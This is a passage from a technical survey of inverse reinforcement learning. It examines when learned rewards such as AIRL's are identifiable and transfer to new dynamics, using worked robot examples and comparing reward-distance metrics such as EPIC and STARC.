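They then average over the expert's actions, which gives b = (I − γP)w, where I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy. They argue that if γ is close to 1 and the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, w must be constant and AIRL recovers the reward. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call this condition necessary and sufficient.

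For any γ below 1, however, I − γP is invertible. If (I − γP)w were zero, w would equal γPw. Averaging with P cannot increase the largest absolute value in w, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so w would have to be zero. For every error b, therefore, exactly one w satisfies the averaged equation, so the equation rules out no errors. The papers obtain a constant w by solving the equation with b = 0, which assumes that the recovered reward was already correct.

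The averaging removes the comparison between actions, which is the only evidence the expert provides. For the robot with disconnected buttons, every entry of P is 1/2, so P − I has rank 1 and passes the test for two states, although we can learn nothing about the reward from the expert's behaviour. A robot with working buttons and an expert that values both states equally has the same P, but in that case we can infer from the expert's even choices that the rewards are equal. No condition on P alone can distinguish these cases.

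The rank condition is not necessary either. In an example from the first paper, the agent moves from state 2 to each of three states with probability 1/3, and never leaves states 1 and 3. P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But suppose the agent has three actions, and in state 2 each leads reliably to a different state. The dynamics are then deterministic and all the states are linked, so Cao and colleagues' result applies. Because the expert chooses the three actions equally often in state 2, the three states must have equal value, and so their rewards must be equal too.

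Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also argue that large environments almost always satisfy the rank condition. They draw each row of P at random and prove that, as the number of states grows, all but one of the singular values of P − I approach 1, so the matrix is far from losing any more rank. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern. But a random row usually lets the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, which a walking robot cannot do. Even where such jumps are possible, the result describes where the expert goes on average, while identification depends on whether a different action would have taken it somewhere else.

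## When a recovered reward transfers to new dynamics

AIRL removes shaping by assuming that the true reward depends only on the state. Many tasks need a reward r(s,a) that also depends on the action, for instance to penalize a robot for using its motors. Demonstrations from one soft-optimal expert in one environment then determine the reward only up to one unknown number per state, however many we record. These unknowns matter only if they change what a new agent does, and observing the expert under a second set of dynamics can remove them.

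### Measuring the loss after transfer

Let π_P(r) be the soft-optimal policy for reward r under dynamics P, and let J_P(r,π) be the discounted return of policy π under r plus λ times its entropy. In this notation, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition for a recovered reward r̂ to be ε-transferable is that, for every P in the set of dynamics,

J_P(r, π_P(r)) − J_P(r, π_P(r̂)) ≤ ε,

where r is the true reward. Transfer is exact if ε = 0. One value of ε has to cover the whole set, so the least favourable dynamics decide it. The definition allows an error because a finite set of recordings never pins down the expert's policy exactly.

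With log π_E as its reward and λ = 1, the pad robot presses the same buttons as before, whatever they now do. Suppose the buttons sometimes do the opposite of what they should. The table compares this robot with one that knows the true reward.

| How often the buttons do the opposite | How often the best policy presses the old button for the pad | Loss from using log π_E |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 0 |
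| 10% | 67% | 0.03 |
| 25% | 61% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 29% | 3.80 |

With working buttons, the best policy earns a total of 12.4 from a start off the pad. The reward log π_E is therefore 0.03-transferable to failure rates of up to 10%, which many engineers would accept, but only 3.8-transferable to all failure rates. A shaped version of the true reward can still transfer usefully to mild changes in the dynamics.

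### How bad the worst case can be

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, is much more pessimistic. It measures the distance between two rewards by removing every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescaling what is left to the same size, and comparing the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and the maximum distance, 1, means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new dynamics differ from the expert's, even in one state, then some rewards that explain the expert equally well are at distance 1 under the new dynamics, or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds if only the discount factor changes, provided that the agent's actions have some effect.

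These theorems assume unlimited data and hold for every expert who is exactly optimal, is soft-optimal, or follows a third common model by applying the exponential rule to ordinary action values. Choosing a different expert of these kinds therefore does not avoid the problem. "Worst case" means the worst of the matching rewards that an algorithm could return. The theorems do not establish how often a real algorithm returns a bad one.

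In the pad robot example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to make a shaped reward produce the wrong behaviour. Take λ = 0 and γ = 0.9, and shape the true reward with Φ = 0 off the pad (state A) and Φ = −100 on it (state B). The shaped reward is 0 for "stay in A", −90 for "switch in A", 11 for "stay in B" and 101 for "switch in B". At γ = 0.9, moving to the pad and staying there earns −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9, so the robot still behaves correctly. If γ drops to 0.89 and these rewards stay fixed, staying on the pad is worth only 11/0.11 = 100, less than the 101 for leaving, so the robot leaves and never returns.

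This example needs rewards about a hundred times as large as the true one. A smaller change in the discount factor γ would need even larger rewards, which the theorems allow because they don't limit reward size. If an engineer can bound the rewards in advance, a small enough change in γ or the dynamics can do only limited damage.

The theorems about dynamics also rely on rewards that depend on where a step ends, r(s,a,s′). Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid whose edges wrap around. During the demonstrations the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 for any of these three moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse these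 signs for moves to the left. The two rewards explain the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor every move is straight, so an agent maximising the first reward goes right and an agent maximising the second goes left.

A reward r(s,a) lacks this freedom, and the theorems about dynamics no longer apply to it. But it can still be shaped, so transfer can still fail, as it does for log π_E after the rewiring. Restricting the class of rewards helps only if the class contains the true reward. Skalse and Abate add that a good prior can serve the same purpose: if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm prefers simple rewards, transfer depends on whether two simple rewards can explain the same expert but lead to different behavior under the new dynamics.

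Misjudging the original environment has a similar effect to changing it. The paper proves that if the observer assumes slightly wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong discount factor while learning, no error bound below 0.5 on the paper's scale can hold for all rewards. A wrong entropy weight λ does less harm because it changes only the size of the recovered reward, not the ranking of policies.

### Watching the expert in two environments

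Suppose that an expert with one fixed reward acts under dynamics P⁰ and then under P¹. Any error in the recovered reward must now be a shaping term in both environments. Cao and colleagues build their identification theorem on this observation. In the form that Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, the two environments are "value-distinguishing" if the equations

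v⁰(s) − γ₀E⁰[v⁰(s′)|s,a] = v¹(s) − γ₁E¹[v¹(s′)|s,a], for every s and a,

hold only when v⁰ or v¹ is constant. Each side is a shaping term in one of the environments. If one of the functions is constant, the shared term is constant too, so the two experts together identify the reward up to a constant.

The rewired pad robot passes this test. Let x be v⁰(B) − v⁰(A) and let y be v¹(B) − v¹(A), with γ = 0.9 in both environments. Up to constants, the two shaping terms are:

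| | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wiring | 0 | −0.9x | 0.1x | x |
| New wiring | −0.9y | 0 | y | 0.1y |

Comparing the two actions in A gives y = −x. Comparing "stay in A" with "stay in B" gives 0.1x = 1.9y, so x and y are both zero. This is because the expert presses the opposite buttons after the rewiring and still heads for the pad 71% of the time, which a preference for particular buttons cannot explain. Under the reward log π_E from the old wiring, it would head for the pad 29% of the time.

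Checking every possible pair v⁰ and v¹ is impractical in a larger environment. Rolland and colleagues turn the condition into a calculation. Let E be the matrix that copies a value v(s) to every action in state s, and let P⁰ and P¹ also stand for the matrices of next-state probabilities, with one row for each state-action pair. When both experts have discount factor γ, their joint behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if

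rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value in v⁰ and v¹. Its rank can be at most 2|S| − 1, because constants are shaping terms under any dynamics. For K experts, the limit is K|S| − 1. In a test with 18 states and 5 actions, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments had the required rank of 35. A grid with 100 cells also had the rank required for its size, when random moves replaced the chosen one 40% of the time for one expert and 20% for the other.

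The experts may also share the dynamics and differ only in how much they discount the future. The requirement is then that no non-constant function of the state has the same average next value whichever action is taken, which is also the corrected condition for identifying a state-only reward from one expert. At λ = 1, a pad-robot expert with γ = 0.9 heads for the pad 71% of the time, and one with γ = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The reward log π_E from the first expert predicts 71% for both, so the second expert's 62% rules it out. Finding two people who discount differently but want exactly the same thing may be harder than changing the environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest that markets change the environment by themselves, since an investor with stable preferences must keep adapting to new conditions.

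### Parts of the world that the agent cannot influence

No number of experts is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state evolves regardless of the agent's actions. Suppose the pad robot's state also records whether it is raining. The robot cannot influence the weather, so adding 5 to the reward in every rainy step does not change how it should act in any climate. Observing experts in both wet and dry places therefore cannot reveal whether the 5 was added. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rank condition always fails when the state includes such an exogenous variable, which rules out full identification in many models of prices, demand or wind.

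The unidentified bonus for rain is harmless if the new robot cannot influence the weather either. An engineer therefore doesn't need to identify the reward fully to use it in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test that determines whether every reward that fits the observed experts also trains the best policy in a given third environment. The reward transfers if the observer could learn nothing new about the reward from a demonstration in the third environment.

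They applied this test to a grid with 400 states, each combining a cell with a wind direction. The experts faced different mixtures of wind. Adding experts narrowed the set of matching rewards, but only up to the fourth expert. The remaining rewards still differed from the true one, but they trained the right policy under a wind distribution that no expert had faced. The test was also applied to a model of a company choosing how much to invest while its productivity varied independently of its choices. Two experts who faced small productivity shocks gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 required for identification, but every matching reward still transferred to an environment with shocks at least fifteen times as large.

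Restricting the reward class helped further. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. When only such sums were allowed, the two experts' behavior was enough to identify all three weights exactly.

### Two experts who are nearly useless together

These rank tests assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. With finite data, the rank condition can hold even when the recordings provide almost no information about which reward is right.

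Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by adding a second expert to their earlier two-state environment, in which actions have no effect and the negated reward explains the expert perfectly. The states and actions are each labelled 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under the first expert's dynamics, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Under the second expert's dynamics, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability to 0.25 + β.

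The second expert has a little influence, and the rank condition holds for any β above zero, so knowing both policies exactly would identify the reward.

At β = 0.1, however, the second expert chooses action 1 in state 0 only 52.4% of the time, while the best policy for the negated reward would choose it 47.6% of the time. The second expert falls only 0.013 short of the optimum under the negated reward. An observer would need about 1,800 recorded choices in state 0 to place the expert's preference two standard errors from 50%, and nearly 200,000 at β = 0.01. With less data, an algorithm could reasonably return the negated reward.

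Now suppose that a new agent uses the negated reward in an environment where it has real control. State 1 is permanent. In state 0, action 0 keeps the agent there and action 1 takes it to state 1. An agent with the true reward moves to state 1 on 79% of the steps it spends in state 0, while an agent with the negated reward does so on only 4%. If the starting state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, their totals under the true reward, including entropy, are 16.20 and 11.39. The loss is 4.81. (The paper's formula for these dynamics has s = 1 where it should have s = 0. As printed, it would give a loss of about 1.1.)

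### Angles between environments

The two experts in this example are technically different but almost redundant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how much two environments differ.

For given dynamics P, the shaping terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a] form a linear subspace U_P of the space of all rewards, like a line or plane through the origin in ordinary space. Principal angles measure the tilt between two such subspaces. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the largest angle, θ_max.

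Constants belong to every U_P, so θ₁ is always zero. If θ₂ is also zero, the two subspaces share another direction, and neither expert reveals anything about the reward along it. The rank condition therefore holds exactly when θ₂ > 0. In the two-state example, θ₂ is 3.8° at β = 0.1 and 36° at β = 0.75, the largest value possible.

A lemma connects these angles to losses. Let ‖r̂ − r‖_P be the distance between two rewards after we add the shaping term under P that brings them closest together. Then the loss under P from using r̂ in place of r satisfies

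(σ/2)‖r̂ − r‖_P² ≤ loss ≤ (1/2η)‖r̂ − r‖_P²,

where η and σ are positive constants that depend on the regulariser, the reward class and the environment. In the example with β = 0.1, the negated reward is at distance 0 from the true one in the first expert's environment, 0.13 in the second's and 1.51 in the new one. The demonstrations test the first two distances, and the new agent's performance depends on the third.

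Suppose that each expert is within ε̂ of optimal for r̂. By the left-hand inequality, each environment confines r̂ to a strip around the true reward. The strip has a half-width of √(2ε̂/σ) and runs without limit in the direction of that environment's shaping terms. Two strips that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small diamond. If they cross at a narrow angle, the diamond is long and thin, and its far corner lies at the half-width divided by sin(θ₂/2). The right-hand inequality turns that distance back into a loss. The recovered reward is therefore ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

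ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) multiplies the bound by about 900 at β = 0.1, but only by 11 at β = 0.75.

With a single expert under P⁰, the strip has no end except the edge of the reward class. Let D be the greatest distance between two rewards in the class. The guarantee for new dynamics P is then

ε_P = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max(P⁰,P)}.

More demonstrations reduce the first term in the braces but not the second, which depends on how far the dynamics have changed. The pad robot's table shows this pattern, since log π_E explained the expert perfectly and its loss still grew with the failure rate. The sine of θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ) times √(|S|/|A|) times the spectral norm of P − P⁰, which measures the size of the change. The guarantee therefore covers a narrower range of dynamics when the expert looks further ahead. The finite D also keeps this result consistent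 with the theorems of Skalse and Abate, which allow rewards of any size.

An engineer who knows the dynamics can compute the angles with a standard matrix decomposition. If the dynamics are estimated, the error in the sine of an angle is at most proportional to the estimation error. A rank calculation is more sensitive to noise, because a small error can give the estimated matrix full rank when the true matrix lacks it. Rolland and colleagues guard against this by requiring the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to be more than γ√(2|A|) times the estimation error. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 2.5.

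### What the guarantees cost in data

To obtain a reward for which all K experts are within ε̂ of optimal, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a method much like dual ascent, which adds up the mismatches from all K environments in each round. After about K²/ε̂² rounds it returns the average of all its guesses. The method needs on the order of

K log(|S||A|/δ)/ε̂²

trajectories from each expert to succeed with probability 1 − δ. Reducing ε̂ to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

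For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constants in the paper's formula make ε more than 3 × 10¹⁵ times ε̂, even before accounting for the angle. Most of this comes from a factor that grows exponentially with 1/((1 − γ)λ), because a nearly deterministic expert almost never takes its second-best action, so its demonstrations contain little information about that action's value. Replacing Shannon entropy with a version of Tsallis entropy that keeps every action's probability positive lowers the factor to about 4 × 10⁹. These are upper bounds for the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far they can be tightened. An engineer can use the theorem to choose between pairs of environments, but not to decide how many demonstrations to collect.

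Their experiment supports the qualitative claim. One expert crossed a grid with a north wind and another with an east wind, and the researchers varied the chance of a gust from 1% to 100%. Raising that chance widened the angle between the two environments and, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, brought the recovered reward closer to the true one. Policies trained on the recovered reward also improved, both under a south wind and on a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before.

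*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later improved the dependence on the amount of data. As described earlier, it shows that the squared error in the weights of a linear reward falls as 1/n for n trajectories. This result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour drops the requirement in their 2024 analysis that every policy visit every state reasonably often. The loss from a small error in the weights is roughly proportional to the square of the error, because the best policy is at a smooth maximum of the objective. A new agent should therefore lose only about 1/n from an error of order 1/√n in the weights.

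### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Villin and colleagues derive a transfer guarantee from this and ask which demonstrations to collect. In their setting, a laboratory can easily change an object's friction or mass, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In each round, the learner picks one set of dynamics from a fixed list, and the expert demonstrates the task under those dynamics.

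The algorithm chooses the next dynamics using a matrix that measures how strongly a small change in each reward weight would alter the best policy under given dynamics. No number of demonstrations under those dynamics will identify the reward along directions where the matrix is zero, such as shaping directions, but a few are enough where it is large. The sum of the matrices for the demonstrations collected so far shows which parts of the reward remain uncertain. The algorithm then picks the dynamics whose matrix is largest relative to this sum.

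The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the algorithm must estimate them. It begins with a warm-up in which it goes through the list in order until its estimate is reliable, and only then starts to choose. If the warm-up takes up at most half of the n rounds, and each round brings one demonstration, the loss under any dynamics on the list is at most of order

d⋆d_U/n,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the list can reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. A tenfold reduction in the loss now takes about ten times as many demonstrations, where the 2024 bound asks for a hundred. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. The corresponding bound for going through the list in order throughout has the length of the list in place of d_U, which is worse if most of the entries are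 redundant.

For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with n. This term measures how much the new environment depends on reward directions that no dynamics on the list reveal. A list that reveals more of those directions can reduce the term, but a better choice from the same list cannot.

The largest saving came in 100 random 49-cell mazes, where the expert valued three goals differently. With active selection from the start, 20 demonstrations gave as low a worst-case loss as 100 taken from the mazes in order, which is the basis for the claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The version with a warm-up, to which the theorem applies, needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with active selection from the start. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows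 that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

Results on unseen dynamics were similar. In the more uneven of the two families of random environments described earlier, the worst loss after 100 demonstrations was 0.13 with active selection from the start, 0.14 with active selection after a warm-up, and 0.20 without active selection. In the other family, all three losses were around 0.03 because its environments were about equally informative. GAIL's much larger losses, given earlier, are not a fair comparison because GAIL learned from a single environment.

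The theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows λ. In the experiments, every state-action pair had its own feature, so any reward satisfied the first assumption, but this is possible only in small environments. If the assumed λ is wrong, the guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model. The mistake cancels out in the common case where the same wrong λ applies to every expert. The recovered reward is then a rescaled version of the true one, and a new agent trained with that λ will still behave as the expert would, provided that the rescaled weights stay within the size limit the method assumes.

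### Which guarantees reach an adversarial critic

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that GAIL is based on the same min–max objective as these theorems. But most of the theorems describe the exact solution of that objective for a suitable class of rewards, which is different from a neural network trained with alternating gradient steps and then frozen.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Does it cover a frozen adversarial critic? |
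|---|---|---|
| Identification from two environments (Cao and colleagues; Rolland and colleagues) | The reward explains both experts exactly | Only if training is perfect |
| Transfer bounds from angles (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) | Each expert is within ε̂ of optimal for the reward | Yes, if the critic meets this condition |
| Number of demonstrations for a given ε̂ (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) | A nearly complete reinforcement learning run for every guess, and an average over all guesses | No |
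| Error of order 1/n in the weights (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) | Linear rewards and the exact minimiser of the min–max loss | No |
| Transfer loss of order 1/n (Villin and colleagues) | The same kind of minimiser, a known λ and the rule for choosing dynamics | No |

The bounds from angles are the most useful for adversarial methods, because they apply to a reward produced by any algorithm. An engineer can also check their main condition without knowing the true reward. To do this, the engineer trains a fresh policy on the frozen critic in each expert's environment, using the expert's λ, and measures how much higher the policy scores under the critic than the expert does. Both scores include entropy, so the engineer has to estimate the expert's entropy from the recordings.

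A flat critic fails this check. In the one-state example with λ = 1, a constant reward makes random choice optimal, so the expert, who takes a₁ 80% of the time, falls short by 0.19 per step. GAIL's critic from training at λ = 0.001 does equally badly unless the engineer first divides it by 0.001, and that works only if the discriminator is extremely accurate. AIRL's state-action reward passes after perfect training, because log π_E makes the expert exactly optimal. But if the reward is checked in only one environment, passing gives only the guarantee for small changes in dynamics.

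Sharing one GAIL discriminator between two environments would not help, because it would still become flat once each learner matched its expert. AIRL is a better starting point. An engineer could train one reward g(s,a) for both environments, with a separate learner and shaping function h for each. Under deterministic dynamics and after perfect training, the error g − r would be a shaping term in both environments. The rank condition would then force this error to be constant, even though g depends on the action.

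## Experiments that reuse a learned reward

AIRL can learn a policy that performs well but a reward that trains new policies poorly. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained AIRL with a state-only reward on the maze task that Fu and colleagues had used to test transfer. The imitation policy scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers then froze the learned reward and trained new policies on it. A new policy scored −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 in a maze with the wall moved. Fu and colleagues had reported −8.82 for the same transfer to the changed maze.

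The imitator learned from a long series of rewards, and only the last one was kept. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this last reward is reasonable for the moves a trained imitator makes, but not for the different moves of a policy that starts from scratch. The same pattern would appear if the reward model had forgotten what it learned earlier in training.

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found an even larger gap with guided cost learning, an older maximum-entropy method. The task was to move a point to a goal in a plane, and the score was the final squared distance from the goal. The imitator scored 0.00, but a new policy trained on its reward from the same starting positions scored 2.07. An imitator's own score is therefore no evidence that its reward is usable, so papers that report only that score, as Xiao and colleagues did for WAIL, don't show whether the reward is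 usable.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

The most direct test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from random weights, and measure that policy's return under the true reward. This tests for grade 2 when run in the original environment and for grade 3 when run under changed dynamics.

A good reward can fail the test if the reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimise it, and a bad reward can pass if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that prefers A to C and C to B. An agent with this reward goes to A until someone blocks the way, and then goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

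Longer training can help distinguish a wrong reward from one that is merely hard to optimise. In the point task, Szot and colleagues trained new policies on AIRL's reward from starting positions that the demonstrations did not cover. The average score improved from 0.53 after 5 million steps to 0.08 after 15 million, three times as many steps as it took to learn the reward. AIRL's reward peaked almost at the goal but was uniformly low away from the demonstrated paths, so a new agent had to find those paths by chance. Such a reward may be good enough in a simulator, where long training is practical, but useless on a physical robot.

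Changing the optimiser serves the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues got their best transfer results when they learned the reward with PPO and then trained a new policy on it with SAC. A stronger optimiser also tests the reward more severely, because it is more likely to find behaviour that the reward overvalues.

The test also needs a constant-reward baseline on tasks that end when the robot falls. Kostrikov and colleagues found on Hopper that termination bias alone can produce a respectable score.

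### Measuring the distance from the true reward

In a benchmark the true reward is known, so researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other is no use, because a shaped or rescaled reward can differ greatly from the original and still lead to the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues proposed the EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which removes shaping and scale first. It replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) with

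R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,Y) − R(s,U,Y) − γR(X,U,Y)],

where X and Y are independent random states and U is a random action. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the added terms cancel it. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for rewards that are equivalent on those transitions to 1 for exact opposites.

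For the pad robot with γ = 0.9 and all states and actions equally likely, the true reward becomes 0.45 for any step that ends on the pad and −0.45 for any step that ends off it. The shaped reward with the old wiring built in becomes the following:

| | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, old wiring | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| True reward, new wiring | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
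| Shaped reward, either wiring | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

If the coverage distribution contains only steps under the old wiring, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. The distance rises to 0.71 with an equal mixture of steps under the old and new wiring, and to 1 with only steps under the new wiring. EPIC can therefore detect that this reward will fail after the rewiring only if the coverage distribution includes steps that were impossible during the demonstrations.

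The theory behind EPIC has the same requirement. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss of return from optimising the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖₂ D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy visits a transition more often than the coverage distribution does. If the new robot makes a move that the distribution leaves out, K is infinite and there is no guarantee.

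A constructed reward called Mirage shows that EPIC distance can be misleadingly small. Mirage matches the true reward except near a distant spot across the maze wall from the agent, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps by a random policy and 0.00005 on steps by an expert, because neither policy often goes near the spot. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.40. New policies trained on Mirage scored about −30.

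On the same mixture, AIRL's state-only reward was at distance 0.40 from the true reward and its state-action reward at 0.89. Two rewards learned from more direct information were much closer, at 0.03 for regression on true rewards and 0.06 for comparisons of trajectories. In both mazes, new policies trained on these two rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, as the small distances would suggest.

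EPIC evaluates a learned reward network on combinations of states that may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the network's outputs are inaccurate for these combinations because they lie outside its training data. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which draws next states from a model of the dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that calculating EPIC exactly requires the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

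*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more basic weakness in EPIC. Suppose two rewards for the pad robot both give 1,000 when it presses "stay" off the pad and lands on it, which never happens under the old wiring. On all other steps, one equals the true reward and the other equals its negative. The two rank policies in opposite orders under the old wiring, but when all transitions are equally likely, their EPIC distance is below 0.002 because the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation.

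STARC metrics (standardised reward comparison) avoid this by using the dynamics of the environment in question. One version picks any fixed policy π, computes its value function V^π under the reward, and replaces the reward with

E[R(s,a,s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′)],

where the average is over the next states that can actually follow. This removes shaping, and with it any difference that averages out over next states. The metric then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. With a random policy as π, the pad robot's rewards become exactly the numbers in the table above. The shaped reward is thus at distance 0 from the true one under the old wiring and at the maximum distance under the new. The two rewards with the shared 1,000 are now at the maximum distance too, as they should be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*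 uses a STARC metric for its worst-case results on transfer.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of returns that the environment allows. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. On a simulated reaching arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. For the negated reward, the estimate was 1.71 and the exact distance is 2. Such estimates can rank several learned rewards, but a single estimate is little guide to how close a learned reward is to the true one.

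All these distances require the true reward, which an engineer who needs imitation learning usually doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting a reward when several methods learn similar ones. But methods that share an ambiguity can return the same wrong reward. If two methods both return log π_E, for example, the distance between their rewards is 0.

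### Rewards designed to be kept

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) designed *f-IRL* to learn a reward that stays useful after training. They keep the discriminator and the reward in separate networks. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and the discriminator then estimates the ratio of the expert's visitation frequency to the policy's in each state. The algorithm raises the reward along trajectories through states that the policy visits too rarely. Once the visitation frequencies match, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the reward stops changing but keeps the values it has built up, much as the multipliers do in dual ascent.

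To test the learned rewards, new SAC policies were trained on them from scratch with the rewards frozen. The table gives the new policies' true returns as a fraction of the expert's, using rewards learned from one expert trajectory. The f-IRL figures are averages over three choices of divergence.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, imitator | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
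| f-IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, imitator | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL, imitator | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL, new policy | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

This is strong evidence that a learned reward can reach grade 2 on simulated robots. The older maximum-entropy method did about as well as f-IRL, so the benefit probably comes from accumulating a separate reward rather than from the particular divergence. The AIRL row is much weaker evidence, because AIRL had already failed to imitate the expert. Ni and colleagues also ran AIRL with SAC, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues blame for its poor rewards.

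Grade 3 was harder to reach. On the ant with two disabled legs, policies trained on f-IRL's reward scored 141.1 and those trained on the maximum-entropy reward scored 145.5. Ni and colleagues report 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, so the three methods scored similarly and all fell below half the true-reward score. The AIRL and true-reward figures match those of Fu and colleagues exactly, and the figure for GAIL's policy, −29.9, is the one Fu and colleagues reported for the maze, not the ant. The comparison therefore seems to combine new runs with previously published results.

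They also tried a safer way to reuse a learned reward r. If a new task has its own reward, an engineer can add the shaping term λ(γr(s′) − r(s)) to it, where λ is a weight (not the entropy weight). A poor r may slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best. In a simulated room with a hard-to-find goal and distracting rewards on the way, adding this term let SAC solve a task on which it otherwise did poorly.

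Energy-based methods also give a reward that does not change, by fitting a model of the expert's data and assigning higher reward where the data are denser. Ni and colleagues mention two early examples, energy-based imitation learning and random expert distillation. Since such a reward need not depend on the learner, it need not become flat when the learner succeeds. But a reward based on density can differ from the expert's own reward. Suppose the pad robot's reward is log μ_E, the exact logarithm of the expert's occupancy measure at λ = 1. This equals log π_E plus a bonus for states that the expert visits often. The expert heads for the pad 71% of the time, but a new soft-optimal policy for this reward would do so 80% of the time. After the rewiring, it would do so 41% of the time, which is better than a clone's 29% but still means heading the wrong way more often than not.

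Later work uses more expressive density models within adversarial training itself. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* builds its critic from flow matching, a technique for generating data by gradually transforming noise. The model computes how badly a state-action pair fits the expert's data and how badly it fits the learner's, and the reward is the difference between these two errors, divided by 0.1. When the expert and learner behave alike, the errors should be equal and the reward zero, as with an ordinary discriminator. According to the paper, the critic can extrapolate poorly far from the demonstrations, so the method also trains the policy to copy suggested actions. The evaluated policies learned alongside the critic, so the results are not evidence about a frozen critic.

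### Rewards away from the demonstrations

In the f-IRL experiments, the new policies faced the same task from the same starting positions. Szot and colleagues changed the starting positions instead of the dynamics. In their point task, four demonstrations approached the goal from different directions. AIRL's reward was high along these four paths and low elsewhere, forming an X. Policies trained on f-IRL's reward scored 1.04 from new starting positions and 0.08 from the old ones. Even maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with an exact calculation scored 0.36 from new positions, though its results and AIRL's varied widely between the three runs.

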